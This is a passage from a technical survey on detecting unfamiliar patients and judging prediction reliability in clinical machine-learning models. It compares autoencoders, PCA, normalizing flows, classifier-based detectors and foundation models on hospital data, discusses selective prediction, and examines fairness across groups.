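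### Comparisons with other reliability methods

Reconstruction error is only one way to check the density principle. In *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability*, Correia, Paredes and colleagues (2025) compared five others, none of them an autoencoder. They used records of 4,412 patients at a private hospital in Indonesia, with sex and seven numerical features, mostly blood tests, for each patient. A logistic regression predicted whether a patient needed inpatient or outpatient care with 73% accuracy. Each method gave every prediction a reliability between 0 and 1, and the researchers measured the error rate in ten equal bands. They repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data, testing on 442 patients each time.

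The most successful method combines both principles. It looks at the training patients within a fixed distance of the new patient and multiplies three numbers:

- the count of these neighbours divided by 9, up to a maximum of 1;
- the share of them whose actual outcome matches the prediction for the new patient;
- the share of them for whom the model makes that same prediction.

If a patient has six neighbours, five of whom had the predicted outcome, and the model makes the same prediction for all six, the reliability is 6/9 × 5/6 × 1 = 0.56.

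The table shows the results for the roughly 330 predictions of outpatient care in each run. About 29% of them were wrong.

| Method | Predictions with reliability above 0.9 | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (DBSCAN) | 63 | 26% |
| Clustering (subtractive) | 25 | 24% |
| Distance to training patients | 127 | 21% |
| Density and local fit combined | 25 | 8% |

The fifth method weighs neighbours that support the prediction against those that oppose it, and it gave no outpatient prediction a reliability above 0.9.

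These figures exaggerate the advantage of the combined method, because it puts far fewer patients in the top band than the distance method. If a hospital trusted the 127 outpatient predictions with the highest combined reliability, about 17% of them would be wrong, compared with 21% for the distance method. Still, of the two, only the combined method can identify a small group with few errors. Being close to many training patients was not enough to make a prediction reliable here, because the two outcome groups overlap heavily and the model makes many mistakes even where training patients are plentiful. Reconstruction error would probably have the same weakness, since it also ignores outcomes.

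*Estimating Pointwise Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Context* (Correia, 2025) extended the work to deaths from cardiovascular disease and forecasts of daily hospital admissions. Methods that combine the two principles again generally did better than methods that use only one.

All the methods in the benchmark search or cluster the training records, so they have the same problem that RelAI was meant to solve. The software in *End-User Confidence in Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictions Applied to Biomedical Data* (Peracchio and Nicora, 2025) avoids this by computing confidence values in advance and storing them in a compact table. A hospital can then look up a patient in less than 0.2 milliseconds without the training data or the model. The results agreed closely with those of earlier methods (an F-score above 0.965, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is evidence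 that the table closely reproduces those methods, including their mistakes.

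## Detection tests on hospital data

Calibration controls how often the flag interrupts clinicians over familiar patients. To test how well it detects unfamiliar patients, researchers choose a group to count as out-of-distribution (OOD), train the autoencoder on other patients, and compute the AUROC of the reconstruction error. Published figures on hospital records range from 50.0% (chance) to 99.8%, depending mostly on which patients count as OOD. Both extremes come from a 2023 benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues. Newer studies have applied reconstruction error to several hospitals at once, but they use it to compare patient populations and do not report a detection AUROC.

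### Recent studies in several hospitals

In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) trained a separate autoencoder for each of three Dutch hospitals, on 44,837 intensive-care patients in total. The hospitals already used software that predicts whether a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge, and the researchers wanted to know whether one shared model could replace the local ones. They left counts of readings out of the features, so charting habits should affect the reconstruction errors less than with the 588 features described earlier.

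The researchers compared two of the three autoencoders on the patients of OLVG, a teaching hospital in Amsterdam. The errors from OLVG's own autoencoder had a correlation of only 0.48 with those from the autoencoder of Maasstad Hospital in Rotterdam, which does not perform cardiac surgery. When the researchers left out the cardiac surgery patients, the correlation rose to 0.87. This fits what a detector should do, since the Maasstad autoencoder had never been trained on such patients.

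Dam and colleagues treat high agreement, such as the correlation of 0.87, as a sign that the hospitals' remaining patients are alike. It could also mean that the error depends mostly on the patient's own record and little on where the network was trained. A patient with extreme blood results would then have a high error everywhere, including at a hospital that treats many such patients.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, studied 10,693 patients from five hospitals in a Dutch heart registry. All had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. The researchers held out one hospital at a time, used the other four for development, and classified a patient as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the autoencoder's anomaly score was above the 90th percentile. A substantial share of patients were OOD at three hospitals, but few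 were at the other two.

Differences between the patients may explain this. At one of the three hospitals, doctors inserted the valve through the artery in the groin in only 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere. At another, 65% of patients were in the third of four classes of heart-failure symptoms, compared with 34% to 52% elsewhere. The error therefore seems to respond to real differences between hospitals. But nobody knows which patients were truly unfamiliar, so the study can't show how many of them the threshold missed.

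### Corrupted values and patient groups in 2020

The research that led to both studies began with less encouraging results. Giovanni Cinà co-wrote both, as well as the three earlier studies that measured detection directly. In the earliest, published in 2020, Ulmer and colleagues compared an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA) with eight models that predict death. For the prediction models, the anomaly score was a measure of uncertainty, such as how much the predictions within an ensemble differed.

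The corruption test multiplies one feature by up to 10,000. Most of the prediction models became more certain as the factor grew, so their detection AUROC fell far below chance. The autoencoder, PCA and two of the prediction models avoided this. One of those two models would be a poor choice for the clinical task, because its AUROC for predicting death on MIMIC-III was only 63%, against 85% for an ordinary network. The other was an ensemble whose training ties each member to its own random point, which keeps the members different from one another.

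The researchers then removed one clinical group at a time from the training data and used it as the OOD group. They tried newborns, ethnic groups, the sexes, elective and emergency admissions, and patients with kidney failure, epilepsy, complicated hypertension or thyroid disease. The methods could detect only the newborns. The autoencoder and PCA also failed on the other groups, although less badly than the prediction models did on groups such as elective admissions.

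Newborns also had the highest share of features whose average differed significantly from the training data. This is expected, since a healthy newborn's heart beats about twice as fast as an adult's. But a high share of such features did not guarantee that a group would be detected, probably because patients in some other groups were scattered among the training patients.

In the last test, one database supplied the training patients and the other the OOD patients. The autoencoder and PCA performed best whether the training data came from MIMIC-III or eICU. The two prediction models that had handled corrupted values also did fairly well when trained on MIMIC-III, but not when trained on eICU, so Ulmer and colleagues did not consider the models' success reliable.

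### A new disease and other treatments in 2021

Zadorozhny and colleagues proposed using patients who fail a dataset's inclusion rules as out-of-distribution (OOD) test cases. Every clinical dataset has such rules, and the excluded patients are already available. A developer can run them through the existing detector, whereas testing a group from inside the training data requires training a new detector without that group.

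They applied the idea to intensive-care records from Amsterdam UMC. The prediction task was again readmission or death after discharge, so the familiar records came from patients on their last day in intensive care. Patients who were still days away from discharge, on a ventilator, or receiving drugs to support their blood pressure counted as OOD. No feature directly recorded whether a patient was on a ventilator, so a detector had to infer this from the other features.

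For five of the six detectors, including the autoencoder, the AUROC rose with the number of days left until discharge. The strongest detector was a *normalizing flow*, a network that uses exactly reversible steps to transform each record into values with a Gaussian distribution, so the record's density can be computed. It detected patients who were four to five days from discharge almost perfectly. For patients on blood-pressure drugs, its AUROC was 97% to 98%.

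For Covid-19, a disease absent from the training data, the autoencoder and PCA both had an AUROC above 70%. The flow model exceeded 90% for both confirmed and suspected cases. The Covid-19 records came from a separate national data collection, so part of the separation may come from how that project processed its data.

AUROC can be translated into a rate of detection if the anomaly scores of familiar and unfamiliar patients follow Gaussian distributions of equal width. With a threshold that flags 5% of familiar patients, the share of unfamiliar patients flagged is

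Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. An AUROC of 70% then means that the software flags about 18% of Covid-19 patients, and 90% means about 57%. Real reconstruction errors are usually skewed, so these are rough figures, but an AUROC of 70% would leave most patients with the new disease unflagged.

### The 2023 benchmark

The benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, published in a medical informatics journal in 2025, is still the most detailed comparison of detection methods on hospital records. It covers 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, all adults who spent at least 48 hours in intensive care. The researchers built the features the same way as in the 2020 study. They tested seven methods that model the patients' features and 17 that work from a trained classifier, and ran every experiment five times.

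The far-OOD tests compare patients from the two databases, and the near-OOD tests split one database by age, ethnicity, sex, type of admission or the unit that first received the patient (*first care unit*). The table gives AUROCs for five detectors on the main tests. "Classifier distance" measures how far a record lies from the training patients inside a trained classifier, and "classifier confidence" uses the highest predicted probability. The two columns come from different types of network.

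| Familiar patients | OOD patients | Autoencoder | PCA | Flow | Classifier distance | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 96.5% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 96.9% | 51.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 99.8% | 99.8% | 87.4% | 99.7% | 13.4% |
| MIMIC-IV, cardiac unit first | Other units first | 79.4% | 75.1% | 31.8% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| eICU, Caucasian | Other ethnicities | 55.1% | 59.1% | 61.1% | 58.4% | 47.1% |
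| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | Younger | 56.8% | 56.8% | 51.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| eICU, over 70 | Younger | 50.0% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 51.6% | 46.3% |

Under the Gaussian approximation, a flag with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 82% of the MIMIC-IV patients when eICU patients are the familiar group. It would catch 31% of the patients from other first care units and 8% of the younger MIMIC-IV patients. The 8% is little better than the 5% that random flagging would catch.

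Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that far-OOD detection seems almost solved, while near-OOD detection remains open. But reconstruction error also responds to charting routines, so a far-OOD AUROC of 99.8% shows that the autoencoder can recognize another database's records, not how much of the difference lies in the patients. Dam and colleagues dropped the counts of readings, so their study could have helped answer that question, but they did not compute this AUROC.

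The near-OOD failures are also ambiguous. A patient of 69 has much in common with one of 71, so an AUROC near 50% could mean that the detector is weak or that the two groups hardly differ in the recorded features. A developer can distinguish these cases by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart, which the 2026 registry study calls a *membership model*. No detector can have a higher AUROC than the best possible membership model, because that model is trained to separate exactly these two groups. If a good membership model also stays near 50%, the features contain too little information to identify the group.

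Overlap can't explain all of the errors on the corrupted records described earlier, since most records with one feature multiplied by 10 are impossible or very unusual. The best detector on them was the *local outlier factor*, which compares the density of records around a given record with the density around its nearest neighbours. Its AUROC was 3.9 percentage points higher than the autoencoder's on eICU and 2.0 points higher on MIMIC-IV.

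### Why PCA keeps up

PCA is a linear method, yet it was within 0.2 percentage points of the autoencoder in both far-OOD tests. The autoencoder was 4.3 points better for first care unit, and PCA was 4.0 points better for ethnicity. On records with one feature multiplied by 10, they differed by at most 0.5 points. The groups in these databases therefore seem to differ in the averages, variances and linear correlations of their features, and a nonlinear network adds little.

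The two methods also use different anomaly scores, at least in the 2020 study. Ulmer and colleagues used PCA's log-probability for a record, not its reconstruction error. Probabilistic PCA describes familiar patients with a Gaussian distribution. With 15 components, the number they chose to match the autoencoder's middle layer, minus the log-probability equals, up to a constant,

½ [ t²/s² + z₁²/λ₁ + … + z₁₅²/λ₁₅ ].

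Here *t* is the distance from the record to the flat surface the components span, and s² is the average variance in the directions the components leave out. The record's coordinate along component *k* is z_k, and λ_k is the variance of familiar patients along that component.

The term t² is the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder. The other 15 terms grow when a patient is extreme in a direction that such an autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. In the two-lab example, PCA with one component recovers the exact log-density, so it ranks the patient at (10, 10) as the most unusual, although the one-unit bottleneck gave that patient no error. A hospital that wants a simple detector could reasonably start with probabilistic PCA, which would also serve as a baseline that any autoencoder should beat. In the Amsterdam study, probabilistic PCA and the autoencoder computed anomaly scores almost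 30 times faster than the other four methods.

### Normalizing flows

The flow's results are much less consistent than those of PCA and the autoencoder. It was the best method in Amsterdam and had a perfect AUROC with eICU as the familiar data, but its AUROC for first care unit was 31.8%, which means that a patient from another unit looked more familiar than a patient from the cardiac unit about 68% of the time. With MIMIC-IV as the familiar data, its AUROC also varied between runs, averaging 87.4% with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points.

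One possible cause is that patients from the other units fall in a region of high density, as simple images do for models trained on varied photographs. Another is that a flow is harder to fit than PCA, and the benchmark had only a third as many patients from MIMIC-IV as from eICU. It is unclear from the benchmark which explanation is right. The Amsterdam result still shows that a flow can find unfamiliar patients whom reconstruction error misses, so a flow is worth including in a hospital's own comparison.

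### Detectors built on a classifier

Developers often prefer detectors that reuse the prediction model because these detectors need no second network. The simplest uses the model's highest predicted probability as its confidence and treats low confidence as a warning. In the benchmark, an ordinary network trained on MIMIC-IV was more confident about a random eICU patient than about a random familiar patient 87% of the time, so the detector's AUROC was 13.4%. When the researchers multiplied one feature by 1,000, the same kind of detector had an AUROC of 14.2% on eICU.

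A transformer, a network that learns which features to weigh against one another, reduced this overconfidence. Its AUROC was 66.1% for eICU patients and 71.3% for features multiplied by 1,000. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found in a two-dimensional example that its confidence still increased in some directions away from the data, so changing the architecture only partly solves the problem.

Measuring distance using the classifier's internal values helped more. The classifier distance in the table is the Mahalanobis distance from a record's internal values to the average for each outcome group. With a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, this method detected far-OOD patients as well as reconstruction error did, and the others nearly as well.

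Lindenmeyer and colleagues in Leipzig also found an advantage for a model that uses distance from the training data. They made artificial OOD patients from MIMIC-III by replacing entries with random numbers or swapping entries between patients. They compared an ensemble of transformers with a transformer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Both predicted death with an AUROC of about 85%, but the distance-aware model gave more reliable estimates of how well the data supported a prediction. The comparison did not include an autoencoder.

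Reconstruction error has a practical advantage over all of these because an autoencoder never uses the outcome, so it works unchanged for models that predict a number. Many clinical models predict a number, such as length of stay or survival time, and have no class probabilities from which to measure confidence. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* describes this gap and develops a detector for such models.

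### Foundation models for tables

A newer kind of prediction model, the *tabular foundation model*, needs no training on the hospital's data. Models such as TabPFN are trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets. At the hospital, the model receives the new patient's data along with a table of past patients with known outcomes, called the context, and returns a prediction without changing its weights. Related models learn from large collections of health records. According to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), these health-record models routinely perform substantially worse when moved to another institution, and nobody has systematically studied how much the two patient populations must overlap before adapting the model is worthwhile.

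Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, show that the usual tests make detectors for tabular foundation models look better than they are. With a random split, the familiar test rows come from the same sources (sellers, users or regions) as rows in the context. When the familiar test rows came from new sources instead, the AUROC of all eight detectors fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on six tasks, and the ranking of the detectors changed. In one table of recorded gestures, low confidence mostly indicated a new source. The model's median confidence was 98% for known gestures from familiar sources, 51% for known gestures from new sources, and 76% for an unknown gesture.

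The hospital benchmarks have a similar limitation. Their familiar test patients come from the same database as the training patients, so a high far-OOD AUROC does not show that a detector could accept ordinary patients at a new hospital while flagging unusual ones. Under the definition Ulmer and colleagues chose, every patient at the new hospital may count as OOD, in which case flagging them all would be correct but useless to a hospital that has just installed the software.

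Wu and colleagues address the problem by hiding one group of sources from the context at a time and computing anomaly scores for the hidden rows. They calibrate their detector against these scores, which show how ordinary rows from a new source usually look. On 14 tables, the detector averaged 7.4 percentage points more than a carefully tuned nearest-neighbour detector. A network of hospitals could calibrate reconstruction error in the same way, but it would have to retrain the autoencoder for each hidden hospital, whereas a foundation model only needs a shorter context.

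Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, test a whole batch of new patients instead of one at a time. Their method, CALD, briefly retrains the final part of the model to keep predicting correctly for a set of known patients while contradicting its original predictions for the new batch. If the new patients resemble the known ones, these goals conflict and the model's loss on the known patients stays high. If the new patients are very different, the goals interfere less and the loss drops, which triggers the alarm.

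On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting shifts that harmed the predictions, and it was less prone to false alarms on harmless ones. The theory guarantees detection only when the shift is extreme, and none of the ten datasets checked for this condition met it. A hospital could stop using a model in response to a batch alarm, but the alarm can't identify which patient a clinician should worry about.

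### Denoising and diffusion models on tables

None of the three hospital studies from 2020 to 2023 trained a denoising autoencoder or checked a residual against the log-density gradient. The last two included a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to the middle layer during training, but this does not make the residual an estimate of the gradient. In the benchmark's main tests, the variational autoencoder's AUROC stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the plain autoencoder's. The hospital results therefore show how well ordinary reconstruction error works, but provide no evidence for or against the theory of denoising.

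Diffusion models come closer to a test because they learn to remove noise. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), a study mainly about reinforcement learning, adds noise to a record, removes it in one step, and uses the error as the anomaly score. On three tables, including the medical dataset Arrhythmia, the method matched or beat the other detectors. The researchers also plotted the error against the negative log-likelihood on artificial data from a mixture of Gaussians. The hospital studies lack this kind of check, though artificial data don't have the codes, gaps and charting habits of real records.

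Arrhythmia is also a small part of what a hospital would need to know. Detecting anomalies within one table is a different task from recognizing kinds of patients that a clinical model was never trained on. The same reservation applies to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which computes several statistics while adding and removing noise and tests them on general-purpose anomaly tables. The survey *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that diffusion models designed for images must be changed to handle mixed data types and missing values, and that results on 47 tables vary considerably between methods.

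### Medical images

Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) tested the log-density gradient more directly on medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, using six image collections ranging from blood cells to chest X-rays. Near-OOD images belonged to categories left out of training, such as diseased tissue, and far-OOD images came from the other collections. The table shows average AUROCs over the six collections.

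| Model | Anomaly score based on | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model trained with healthy labels | Reconstruction error | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| Normalizing flow | Density | 56.3% | 35.4% |
| Normalizing flow | Log-density gradient | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| Diffusion model | Log-density gradients at five noise levels | 83.3% | 93.7% |

In the flow models, the gradient was a much better signal than the density. Density did worse than chance on far-OOD images, probably because simple images can have a high density under a model trained on complicated ones. The diffusion model that combined gradients from five noise levels did best of the four on average, and it took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for the reconstruction method. These results are the best evidence from medicine that the gradient is worth measuring, but images have neighbouring pixels and consistent scales,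 which patient records lack.

The last method's performance depended heavily on its training images. With blood cells as the familiar data, its near-OOD AUROC was 89.6% after training on colon tissue, 88.6% after training on blood cells, and 59.7% after training on everyday photographs. A model trained on colon tissue does not estimate the density of blood-cell images, so the theorem alone can't explain the 89.6% result.

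Choosing among detectors built on a classifier is no easier for images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 of them on microscope images of tissue, endoscopy and magnetic resonance scans, and found that the best methods for everyday photographs were likely to be poor choices for medical images. *CURE-OOD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict cancer survival from CT scans. Changing the scanner settings made the predictions noticeably less accurate, and common detectors designed for classifiers could fail to recognize the changed scans.

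## Whether flagged patients are the ones the model gets wrong

The hospital tests measure how well reconstruction error separates unfamiliar patients from familiar ones, but a clinician who sees a flag needs to know whether the prediction is wrong.

### Unfamiliarity and error

The table gives invented examples for a model that learned to predict death in intensive care from adults' records.

| | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
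|---|---|---|
| Familiar patient | A 75-year-old with heart failure and stable readings gets a low risk and survives | A 75-year-old with the same readings gets a low risk and dies of a blood clot in the lungs |
| Unfamiliar patient | A patient with a new virus and several failing organs gets a high risk and dies | A healthy newborn gets a high risk because a heart rate of 140 would be dangerous in an adult |

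A perfect detector of OOD patients would flag the newborn and the patient with the new virus, but only the newborn's flag would prevent a mistake. The detector would not warn the clinician about the patient with the clot.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that developers should judge a detector by how well it discards a model's wrong predictions. They tested six detectors on 27 sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, with two networks each. Very good OOD detection could give a false impression of safety, and comparing detectors by how well they detected OOD images did not identify the one that found the most errors.

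How often models get unfamiliar patients wrong varies widely. Ulmer and colleagues' networks for predicting death still worked well when they moved between MIMIC-III and eICU. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models of chronic kidney disease, which had an AUROC of 100% on test patients from their own dataset but 48% to 58% on 100 patients from MIMIC-IV. Those 100 patients are a demonstration sample, so the result illustrates a large drop but doesn't measure it precisely. An autoencoder would probably reconstruct the new patients poorly in both cases, but flagging them all would help only with the kidney models.

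### Changes that no input signal can detect

An autoencoder can miss a concept shift, and so can any other signal s(x) that depends on the record alone. The share of patients that such a signal flags is the total probability of the records for which it exceeds the threshold T:

P(flag) = ∫ p(x) dx, taken over all x with s(x) > T.

The relation between features and outcomes, p(y | x), does not appear in this formula.

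Suppose 30% of patients with a certain set of readings used to die, and a new drug lowers this to 10%. The model still predicts 30%, or 300 deaths among 1,000 such patients, when only 100 would die. Reconstruction error, the model's confidence and distance inside a classifier would all stay the same, because the readings are the same. In practice, many changes also alter the records, and patients may then be flagged.

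Only outcomes can reveal a pure concept shift, and hospitals observe many outcomes for only some patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies predictions of abnormal blood results in eICU, where a result exists only if a clinician ordered the test. In its partly simulated experiments, a hospital that corrected for only the change in patients or only the selective testing could misjudge how well the model worked.

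### Correct and false flags among 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients, of whom 200 (2%) are OOD and 9,800 are familiar. A flag with a 5% false-alarm rate goes off for 490 of the familiar patients, no matter how many OOD patients it catches. The table compares a weak detector with a strong one.

| | Catches 10% of OOD patients | Catches 90% of OOD patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, under the earlier Gaussian approximation | 60% | 98% |
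| Correct flags | 20 | 180 |
| All flags | 510 | 670 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 4% | 27% |
| Wrong predictions among flagged patients | 55 (11%) | 103 (15%) |
| Wrong predictions among the others | 985 (10.4%) | 937 (10.0%) |

The last two rows assume that the model is wrong about 10% of familiar patients and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and that false alarms fall on familiar patients at random. Under these assumptions, the model makes 1,040 errors, and the strong detector flags only 103 of them. The error rate is 10.4% among all patients and 10.0% among those the detector doesn't flag. Most errors involve familiar patients because there are so many of them.

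A flag is much more likely to be correct when unfamiliar patients are common. If a new disease accounts for 20% of admissions, 1,800 of the strong detector's 2,200 flags are correct, or 82%. With a detector as weak as the Amsterdam autoencoder was for Covid-19, about 47% of flags would be correct.

### Flags on the sickest patients

False alarms are not spread randomly across patients. In *Novel architecture for gated recurrent unit autoencoder trained on time series*, Merkelbach, Schaper and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder on 49,599 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III. The network compresses each patient's measurements over time into one vector and reconstructs every series from it. About 14% of the patients died within 28 days. Mortality was five times as high among admissions with high reconstruction error as among those with low error, even after the researchers left out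 the 1% with the largest errors.

The autoencoder never received the outcome. It works on the raw measurements without interpolating between them, so filled-in values probably don't explain the pattern. The network reproduces slow trends but smooths over sudden spikes, and unstable patients probably have more spikes. The researchers were looking for groups of similar patients and did not test a prediction model, so their result does not show whether high error goes with wrong predictions.

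Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a detector may also flag patients with a rare outcome because few of them were in its training data, even though they are an essential part of the data. They advise developers to monitor the anomaly scores of such groups. In their Amsterdam data, they trained detectors on patients ready for discharge. Most were better at flagging patients who died in intensive care than patients transferred to another hospital's unit. The researchers considered this reassuring because transferred patients more closely resemble those ready for discharge.

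The same pattern would be a problem for a model that predicts death. Suppose 13% of patients die, the software flags 5% of all patients, and flagged patients die five times as often as the rest. The software would then flag 21% of the patients who die and less than 3% of the survivors. Clinicians who followed the warnings would disregard the model mostly for patients in danger. The 2022 method of Nicora and colleagues was an extreme case, because it flagged nearly all the patients who died.

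A flag that merely tracks severity can still look good in an evaluation. If the model predicts survival for almost everyone, most of its errors are on patients who die, so the flag will find many of those errors. Guérin and colleagues report that detectors improve when developers remove misclassified examples from the detector's training data. In death prediction, this would remove mainly patients who died, leaving the autoencoder even fewer examples of severe illness to train on.

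### Accuracy among the patients kept

A more relevant test is to rank the patients in a test set by anomaly score, set aside those with the highest scores, and measure how often the model is wrong about the rest. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses the standard terms *coverage*, for the share of predictions kept, and *risk*, for the error rate among them. If the signal is useful, risk falls steadily as coverage decreases. If risk stays flat, the signal is no better than setting patients aside at random, and if risk rises, the software is discarding the model's better predictions.

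A detector can be good at recognizing unfamiliar inputs but bad at identifying the ones the model gets wrong. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasounds without annotations, then tested them on images with these additions. The table shows results for one of their two networks. The last column gives the probability that the detector scores a random wrong prediction as more suspicious than a random correct one.

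| OOD images | Signal | AUROC for unfamiliar images | AUROC for wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs with a ruler | Classifier confidence | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| Skin photographs with a ruler | Classifier distance | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Ultrasounds with annotations | Classifier confidence | 55.8% | 66.3% |
| Ultrasounds with annotations | Classifier distance | 77.1% | 52.7% |

Distance was much better at recognizing the altered images but worse at finding errors. Discarding the images with the largest distances could leave a set of predictions less accurate than the full set. Reconstruction error could well have the same weakness. Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using distance and confidence together, though this means discarding more predictions.

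The accuracy test itself also had a flaw. Editing the rulers and annotations out of 478 images showed which predictions were correct only because of those additions. The share of such predictions rose among the out-of-distribution images that passed the confidence check. The model's accuracy looked better, but it would fall if rulers stopped appearing beside the same kind of mole.

Recent clinical studies mostly apply the test to the model's own uncertainty. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition Classification*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) predicted 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from records and chest X-rays. Their main model had an AUROC of 73.9% on all patients. When they set aside growing shares of patients with uncertain predictions, the AUROC averaged 70.5% across coverage levels, so setting these patients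 aside made the model's ranking worse on average.

They trace this to confident errors on uncommon conditions. Most patients do not have an uncommon condition, so the model's confident predictions are usually "absent", and the affected patients who remain after deferral are likely to be the ones it missed. Giving the uncommon conditions more weight in training raised the average to 76.4%, but the usual overall measure of calibration got worse, so a developer relying on that measure would have rejected the better model.

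Deferral worked better in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*. The software withheld 18 of 1,000 predictions, 12 of which were wrong. Those 12 were about a third of all errors, and withholding the 18 predictions reduced the error rate from 3.4% to 2.2%.

A model can perform better on the patients it keeps mainly because it keeps the easy ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, accuracy on gastrointestinal images rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when the software kept only the quarter it was most confident about. Most of the gain came from normal images, and the three quarters passed to experts contained most of the abnormal images still to be found. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* found that deferral worked largely by removing small tumours. A risk-coverage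 curve therefore needs to be reported with a description of who was set aside. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) does this for death prediction on 54,473 stays in MIMIC-IV, giving separate abstention rates for patients who died and patients who survived. Models with fewer false positives among the kept patients generally abstained on more patients, so a fair comparison also requires equal coverage.

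None of these studies ranks patients by reconstruction error. RelAI partly does this by comparing trusted and flagged patients, but it uses only one threshold. A hospital with outcomes for its test patients could plot the comparison at every threshold for the autoencoder alone in an afternoon.

The hospital would also need to check that reconstruction error helps predict the model's mistakes beyond what the model's confidence already does. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested this for a signal derived from maps of the image regions that influence a classifier. For findings that one network reported as present, adding the signal to two existing signals changed the AUROC for detecting errors by between −2.3 and +0.2 percentage points across three datasets.

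### Whether OOD detection answers the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that a classifier learns only what separates its own classes, so its confidence and internal values may not show that an input belongs to none of them. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Using distance between the network's internal values to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 53.7%, where 50% is chance, because telling the training classes apart had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

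An autoencoder does not depend on a classifier, but Li and colleagues extend the objection to models of the data density. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a record is OOD rises with the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x),

and a model trained on familiar patients estimates only the denominator. The ratio depends on which unfamiliar patients arrive.

In their one-dimensional example, familiar values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow the same Gaussian shifted to mean 2. The reconstruction error of an ideal denoiser grows with the distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that treats higher values as more suspicious reaches 92.1%, the best possible, even though it corresponds to a density model centred far to the left of all the data, which describes familiar patients poorly. The denoiser scores lower because it also flags unusually low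 values, and these are nearly all familiar. But a developer can choose the better detector only after learning that the unfamiliar patients will have high values.

Density also depends on the scale of measurement. If the logarithm of a lab value is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density peaks at a lab value of 1 on the logarithmic scale and 0.37 on the original scale. Taking logarithms, which helps with skewed lab values, therefore changes which patient counts as most typical. The ratio is the same on either scale.

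Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether the aim is to detect a shift or to cope with it. For images from a different hospital, they would often prefer a model that still predicts correctly to a warning that the images are different. Some detection methods make a model less accurate under a shift. For example, training a classifier to be uncertain about sample outliers lowered its accuracy on altered images by more than 10%.

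The objection is weaker for two uses of the flag. One is catching charting errors, which the clinician should correct whether or not the prediction is right. Lindenmeyer and colleagues tested this in experiments on predicting death. With a threshold that flags 30% of familiar patients, an ensemble missed 1.6% of the records in which random numbers replaced some entries, and a model that uses distance from the training data missed 0.6%. When the replacement entries came from other patients, so that each was realistic on its own, the two models missed 34% and 22%. Flagging 30% of records at random would miss 70%. These results show that unfamiliar input can be detected, but both detectors used the prediction model's uncertainty, and reconstruction error may not work as well.

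In the other case, a new disease, the hospital has no outcomes for the first weeks, so it can't measure the model's accuracy on these patients or apply the local fit principle to them. The only evidence available is that the input is unfamiliar. The model's own uncertainty is a poor substitute. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that abstaining based on confidence became worse at picking out the easy inputs as the data shifted further from the training data, and it concludes that developers should add a way to detect shifts. Similarly, *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) reports that abstaining on fewer than 3% of images improved results on data like the training data, but some results worsened on a different collection.

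### Flags by sex, ethnicity and age

A flag can be unfair to a group if it goes off too often, because the group's members are left without a usable prediction. This may have happened in the multiple sclerosis study, where all five patients who were not Caucasian were flagged. A flag that goes off too rarely can also be unfair, because clinicians then trust a model that works badly for the group.

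A hospital can't count on the flag to reveal that a group was missing from the training data. In the benchmark described earlier, at a 5% false-alarm rate, an autoencoder trained on Caucasian patients in eICU would flag about 7% of patients of other ethnicities, and one trained on patients over 70 would flag younger patients about as often as older ones. Nicora and colleagues' method rated predictions for women about as reliable as those for men, although the model was trained only on men.

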